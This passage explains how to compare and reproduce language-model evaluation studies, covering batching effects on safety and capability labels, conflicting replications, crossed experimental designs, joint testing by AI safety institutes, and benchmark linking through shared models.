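The two batching studies share an author, a serving program and six benchmarks, and they use similar scorers for refusals. An author who knows the unpublished details of an experiment can repeat it more closely, but is also likely to repeat debatable choices, such as counting TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark in both studies. The safety-to-capability ratios on the shared models could therefore agree even if that choice is questionable.

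The shared scorer matters even more. The manual review of the first study's flips could reveal the scorer's mistakes because the review did not rely on the scorer, but a second study that also used phrase matching could not. A new scorer helps only if its mistakes differ from the old one's. For example, two language models used as scorers would agree on the wrong label if both labeled polite refusals as compliance.

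If two teams use the same prompts, and those prompts happen to include unusually many for which two answers are almost equally likely, both teams will overestimate how often the model changes its answer, even if they use different hardware.

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack by trying them on three models. They later included one of these, a Qwen model, among the test models. They discovered the overlap after running the tests and warn that this model's measured vulnerability may be too high.

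### When two repeats disagree

Two teams can repeat the same study and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Suppose a finding is true and each team has 80% power to detect it. In 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), one team will get a significant result and the other won't. With 50% power, the share rises to half.

ReproNLP is a series of exercises in which teams repeat published evaluations of language software, and it provides several real examples of disagreement. The teams repeat human ratings of generated text rather than tests of model behaviour, but two conflicting repeats raise the same problem. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports that two laboratories repeated a comparison of two programs that summarise documents. Raters gave the better summary rank 1 and the other rank 2, or gave both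 rank 1 if the summaries were identical, so a lower average is better.

| | MemSum | NeuSum | MemSum's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1.38 | 1.57 | 0.19 |
| First repeat | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Second repeat | 1.49 | 1.46 | −0.03 |

Both repeats seem to have found a near tie, and the original may have overestimated MemSum's lead. Belz and colleagues record the first repeat as agreeing with the original and the second as disagreeing, because a ranking of two programs can only match or reverse. But the repeats differ from each other by less than the first differs from the original. Even with 100 comparisons, chance would typically move such a lead by about 0.1 (recomputed).

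Other conflicts are too large to dismiss in this way. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three studies that were each repeated twice, with one repeat agreeing strongly with the original and the other contradicting it. Huidrom and Belz gave panels of language models the same texts and instructions as the human raters. If the panels' ratings agreed strongly with one another and with only one of the repeats, they considered that repeat more likely to be right. In all three cases, the panels' ratings agreed with the original study and the repeat that supported it.

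Belz and colleagues have adopted this check, but they caution that a contradicted repeat may still have been done carefully, with an unusual group of raters. The agreement among panels is also weaker evidence than it looks. For one study, Huidrom and Belz used nine panels of four models drawn from the same six, so any two panels shared at least two models. Another study compared only three programs, so rankings could easily match by chance. Language models and people may also share a bias, such as a preference for fluent text, in which case agreement between them would not show that either is right.

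A panel of judges can help with robustness findings only by rescoring the two teams' saved answers. If the model gave the two teams different answers, no judge can determine from the text which one it "really" gives. Both may be correct for the hardware, prompts or model version each team used.

When studies disagree, siding with the majority is unreliable. Two results against one favour the majority if all three studies measured the same thing and made independent errors. If the two that agree share a scorer, they may count as little more than one result on anything that depends on scoring. If the finding holds on one kind of GPU but not on another, no single answer is correct for both.

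### What repeats and controlled experiments can each show

A controlled experiment can test only the factors that its designers thought of. Nobody set out to test whether Takemoto's scenarios were balanced, or whether a program was sending correct answers to the model. Researchers found both problems because they had rebuilt or audited an existing study and noticed something that made no sense. Repeating a study also shows whether its published description is complete enough for someone else to use, which a team doesn't test when it varies its own experiment.

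Attempts to repeat published findings also measure the combined effect of everything that changes between laboratories, whereas Xu and Chen's rerun on a second GPU measures only the effect of changing the GPU.

Repeating a study is a much worse way to identify causes. Kadadekar could trace flips to the standard kernels because he changed only the kernels. A new team using its own GPU, prompts and scorer could not have done so.

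The repeats described here also don't show what share of published findings would fail. Researchers choose which findings to repeat, sometimes because they already doubt them, and they can finish a repeat only if the code still runs and the model still exists. Controlled experiments also involve selection, because researchers choose the models and prompts, but the comparison remains valid for those models and prompts.

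Oh and Demberg combined the two approaches by repeating Takemoto's experiment exactly before changing the labels to (A) and (B). Their repeat matched the original result, so they could attribute the later reversal in preferences to the new labels rather than to their sampling settings or a different copy of the model.

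## Designing and reporting a comparison on shared models

Anyone comparing two finished studies has to decide which prompts to include and how close two results must be to count as agreement. Someone who has already seen the results can make those choices in a way that produces agreement, even unintentionally. The procedure below therefore has the analyst make as many decisions as possible before seeing the results.

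1. Write down the claim and its kind. "Batching flips safety labels more often than capability labels" is a claim about a ratio. "Batching makes models less safe" is about direction and needs different counts.
2. List the shared models, choose the criterion for agreement and decide how to classify disputed benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. Anyone who already knows the main results should say so and report what happens under each reasonable choice.
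3. Confirm that both teams tested the same version of each model. For downloaded models, compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. For hosted models, compare the dated version names.
4. Keep only the prompts and conditions, such as batch sizes, that both studies used. If the prompt lists are unavailable, match on benchmarks and say so.
5. Rescore both sets of saved answers with one scorer, and check a sample of its labels by hand.
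6. Report the counts for each shared model in both studies before calculating any average.
7. Give the results for the matched subset, the unmatched models and the full sets together.
8. List every remaining difference. Include settings that a team did not record, such as the first batching study's version of vLLM, because nobody can confirm that they stayed the same.
9. Name the models in the conclusion, and don't credit the result to any factor that changed together with others.

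For the batching studies, steps 4 and 5 require the stored answers. The table shows how far the published counts go without them.

| Models | All flips, first study | All flips, second study | Safety-to-capability ratio, first study | Safety-to-capability ratio, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 14 | missing | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 19 | missing | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 26 | 25 | missing | 11.9 |
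| Matched subset | 55 | 58 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Unmatched models | none | 125 | none | 0.96 |
| Full set | 55 | 183 | 3.7 | 1.36 |

The first column gives the number of flips Kadadekar retested for each model, taken from his description of the H100 rerun. Nine of those 55 flips came from the experiment with prompt lists, while every other figure in the table covers only the main sweep. The totals for each model are very close, but they mix safety and capability flips, so they don't show whether each model kept its asymmetry. A complete report would fill in the three missing ratios.

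This conclusion fits the evidence: "On Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, automatically scored safety labels flipped 3.7 times as often as capability labels in the first study and 3.3 times as often in the second. The counts are too small to rule out a twofold change in this ratio between the studies. The studies differed in GPU, prompts, seed and part of the scoring, and nobody has checked the second study's flips by hand. Four other models, tested only in the second study, showed no such asymmetry as a group."

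This sentence overstates the result: "A second study on different hardware replicated the finding that batching weakens safety more than capability." It doesn't name the models, so readers will apply it to language models in general. "Weakens" is wrong because most of the shared models' safety flips in the second study were towards safe behaviour. The sentence also mentions only the change in hardware, which suggests that the GPU made no difference, but another change between the studies could have offset the GPU's effect.

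### Separating the causes with new runs

On the shared models, the batching studies disagree most clearly about the direction of the safety flips. To find out whether the GPU or the prompts caused this disagreement, a team could run all three models on both GPUs with both sets of prompts. This is a two-by-two crossed design.

Each prompt set has 953 prompts (468 safety and 485 capability), assuming the first study used as many as the second. Each model answers every prompt alone and at five batch sizes, which makes 5,718 answers per run. Testing three models under four combinations of GPU and prompt set takes 12 runs, or 68,616 answers. Repeating one prompt set on each GPU, with nothing changed, adds 6 runs, for a total of 102,924 answers. This is feasible, since Kadadekar reports 127,224 records for the follow-up study and its extensions. Prompts that appear in both sets could be run once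 per GPU if the batches were arranged to allow it, which would lower the total.

The software, numerical precision and scorer must stay the same. The prompts in each set must also enter the batches in the same order on both GPUs, or the batch contents will change along with the hardware.

In the next table, each cell gives the shared models' unsafe flips minus their safe flips. Two values are the published results (22 − 14 and 7 − 36), and the other two are invented.

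| | First study's prompts | Second study's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop GPU | +8 (first study) | +2 (invented) |
| Workstation GPU | −25 (invented) | −29 (second study) |

A team could draw four comparisons from such data.

| Comparison | Result in the example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation minus laptop, averaged over the prompt sets | (−33 − 31)/2 = −32 | The effect of changing the machine |
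| Second prompt set minus first, averaged over the GPUs | (−6 − 4)/2 = −5 | The effect of changing the prompts |
| GPU effect with the second prompts minus GPU effect with the first | −31 − (−33) = +2 | Whether the GPU's effect depends on the prompts |
| First run minus its exact repeat | not in the example | Variation between identical runs |

The first two effects add up to −37, the whole difference between the published results. In this example, the GPU would explain most of the reversal. If the two invented values were swapped, the prompts would explain most of it, but the published results would be the same.

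The GPU comparison is more precise than the comparison between prompt sets because it compares each prompt with itself. It could also test the earlier suggestion that the reversal occurs because the same near-tied prompts start from a different label on each machine. The team would count how many of the answers each model gave alone had different labels on the two GPUs. The comparison between prompt sets is also affected by which prompts each study happened to draw. The exact repeat doesn't measure this variation, so the team would have to estimate it by resampling prompts.

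A smaller version would run only the second study's prompts on the laptop, which means generating 17,154 answers across the three models. With the saved answers, this fills three of the four cells and splits the difference between the studies into a GPU part and a prompt part. It can't show whether the GPU's effect depends on the prompts. It also requires restoring the first study's software, whose version is unknown, so the team should first rerun some of the old prompts and check that the new answers match the saved ones.

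When a team tests every combination of settings, each added factor with two settings doubles the number of runs. A new scorer is the exception, because the team can apply it to answers it already has.

### Several groups testing the same models

Teams that agree in advance to test the same model don't have to search for shared models afterwards. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The US team measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%.

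The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their programs extracted answers from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Someone comparing three published papers would have seen a 6.5-point disagreement on a shared model without being able to explain it.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The teams looked for errors because their scores differed, so they would have had no reason to look for an error that lowered all three scores equally. Singapore's score is the only one marked as updated. The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing, which would at least show which choices came before the results.

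On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US team scored 82.7 and the UK team 73.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The US prompt asked for reasoning and gave more detailed instructions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the 9.4-point gap. A run with reasoning and basic instructions, and another with detailed instructions and no reasoning, would have completed a two-by-two design. Only the US team ran the third test, on multilingual questions, so the institutes can't be compared on it.

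Later exercises involved more countries but divided the work differently. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, and its lessons were that scoring is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic evaluation has limits.

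The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, a total recomputed from its list of datasets. Singapore ran the main tests on two models in nine languages, while the other participants helped with translation and judged the results in their own languages. France and Korea also ran variations.

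One institute ran the main tests, so hardware and software can't explain differences between languages. But each language had its own translators and human judges, so a lower pass rate in one language could reflect the model, the translation or stricter judges. Having every institute judge the same sample of English answers would show how much the judges differ. The human judges could also see the labels assigned by two language models, which may have increased agreement between the human and model labels. Seah and colleagues describe the two agents in their lists of models only as a larger closed model and a smaller open one. A later team would need the agents' names and versions to include them in a comparison.

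Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the models in the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recorded each institute's role in all three exercises, including whether it ran models itself, and found no published exercise after the third. Who ran the models also matters for replication, because if nine participants analyse one set of answers, the data have been collected only once.

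In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results alongside those for their own models. The two reports therefore cover the same models but use mostly different tests. If both companies found that a model behaved badly under pressure, that would suggest the behaviour isn't limited to one set of tests, but a disagreement could come from differences between the tests alone.

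By contrast, in the 2025 robustness task of ELOQUENT, a European series of shared tasks for evaluating language models, every team received the same 18 questions, translated into 15 languages, but no two teams ran the same model. The task tested whether a model's advice and stated values changed with the language or style of the question. Karlgren, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task*, list four teams, seven models and 35 combinations of model, language and style. One team used Llama 3.3 70B, and another used a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B. Teams could also change the prompts to suit their systems. Comparisons within a team are still informative, such as GPT-4.1's answers to ten styles of the same question, but any difference between teams could be due to the model. Those differences would have been easier to interpret if every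 team had also run the same small model.

### Linking many studies through shared models

A shared model can also connect studies that otherwise have little in common. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure ability, have long had to compare scores from different versions of an exam. If some people take both versions, or some questions appear in both, psychometricians can use those results to work out how much harder one version is and adjust the scores, which is called equating.

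Suppose model S scores 50% on a first test and 27% on a second, while model T takes only the second and scores 50%. We can predict T's score on the first test using log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. S has log odds of 0 on the first test and −1 on the second, so the second is harder by 1. T has log odds of 0 on the second test, so its predicted log odds on the first are 1, which corresponds to a score of 73%.

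Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended this approach to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their equation is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

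They had only 1,324 scores, covering 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs (recomputed), and chose the values that best fitted them. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The same algebra determines how much overlap is needed to link benchmarks. If no chain of shared models connects two groups of benchmarks, raising every capability and difficulty in one group by the same amount doesn't change any prediction, so the groups can't be compared. A new benchmark adds two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. Two shared models with known, different capabilities are enough to calculate both, but checking the equation requires at least a third. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. When they relaxed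 this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low capabilities.

The shared models also need scores in a useful range. If they all score near zero on a benchmark, a reader can tell that it is hard but not how hard. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem for models outside the range of those used to set a scale, and proposes generating new test items near each such model's limit.

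In the batching case, nobody knows how often Phi 3.5 Mini would have flipped on the laptop, but linking could provide an estimate. On the shared models, the odds of a capability flip were 1.4 times as high in the second study as in the first (14 flips against 10). If the new conditions changed Phi's odds by the same factor, its 45 capability flips would have been about 32 under the first study's conditions. Given the uncertainty in the factor from chance alone, that number could be anywhere from about 14 to about 70 (all recomputed, treating flips as independent). Even the low end is well above the first study's average of about 3 capability flips per shared model, which supports attributing most of the rise in the overall rate to the choice of models. But nobody has tested whether the change in conditions affected Phi as it affected the others, which this estimate assumes.

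Linking individual prompts takes far more models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used between 3,467 and 4,680 models, depending on the benchmark, to estimate each question's difficulty. Every model answered every question, so the models could link the subsets. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) warns that methods based only on right and wrong answers become unstable with few models, and gains information by also using which wrong option a model picked. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the estimates also depend on which models are tested. A question's difficulty among small chat models may differ from its difficulty among large ones.

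Missing data is another obstacle. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions were often unavailable. Many of their scores came from outside sources that had tested models with different setups, and they used the highest score when a model had several. Taking the highest score is reasonable for estimating capability, but it discards the differences between settings that a robustness study measures. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a public repository for evaluation results, including answers to individual questions. If robustness studies used it, readers could match their results by prompt without asking each team for its files.

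### Whether all items rank models alike

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that every benchmark with a positive slope ranks the models in the same order, by capability. Their data contain exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models that did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions still accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

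In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested the assumption on individual questions. DIF stands for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question favours one group over another of equal ability. The groups were the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi model families.

For each of five benchmarks, the researchers took the answers of between 1,823 and 5,000 models, most of which users had uploaded to a public site. They adjusted for the models' general abilities and measured how strongly each question still favoured some model families. They then kept the half of the questions with the smallest family differences, weighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To keep the test fair, they chose the questions using models from half of the uploaders and ranked the models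 from the other half. As a control, they drew 1,000 random sets of questions of the same size and mix.

The rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed with the selected questions | Typically reversed with random questions |
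|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the benchmarks, choosing questions by their family differences reversed many more close pairs than choosing them at random. On WinoGrande, it made no difference, because random selections already reversed a third of the pairs. On the same four benchmarks, choosing by family differences also reversed close pairs within one family about 10 points more often than random selection did, so part of the effect is unrelated to family.

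The assumption of a single order is therefore good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models that score within a point of each other. Zheng and Yang's adjustment for ability also suggests that a single order is only approximate. When they chose its number of dimensions by how well it predicted answers left out of the fitting, they needed between 8 and 128, whereas Ho and colleagues' equation uses a single number. They don't interpret these dimensions as separate abilities, and they can't rule out that some of the remaining family differences are real differences in skill. The effect was smaller, between 7.5 and 23.1 points on the four benchmarks, when they adjusted for ability in another way. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so there is no simple correction.

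Two studies of the same benchmark can rank two closely matched models in opposite orders if they draw different questions, even when the studies are otherwise identical. The families of the shared models also matter. If the second study's prompts happen to suit Llama models, linking the studies through Llama models will make those prompts look easier for every model.

Zheng and Yang studied correct answers, and nobody has run the same test on flips, but the batching case has the same weakness. The estimate of 32 capability flips for Phi 3.5 Mini relies on two Llama models and one Qwen model. Testing those three on more prompts would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether running on the laptop affects Phi the same way. Running the second study's 485 capability prompts through Phi on the laptop would measure its flips directly and require 2,910 answers.
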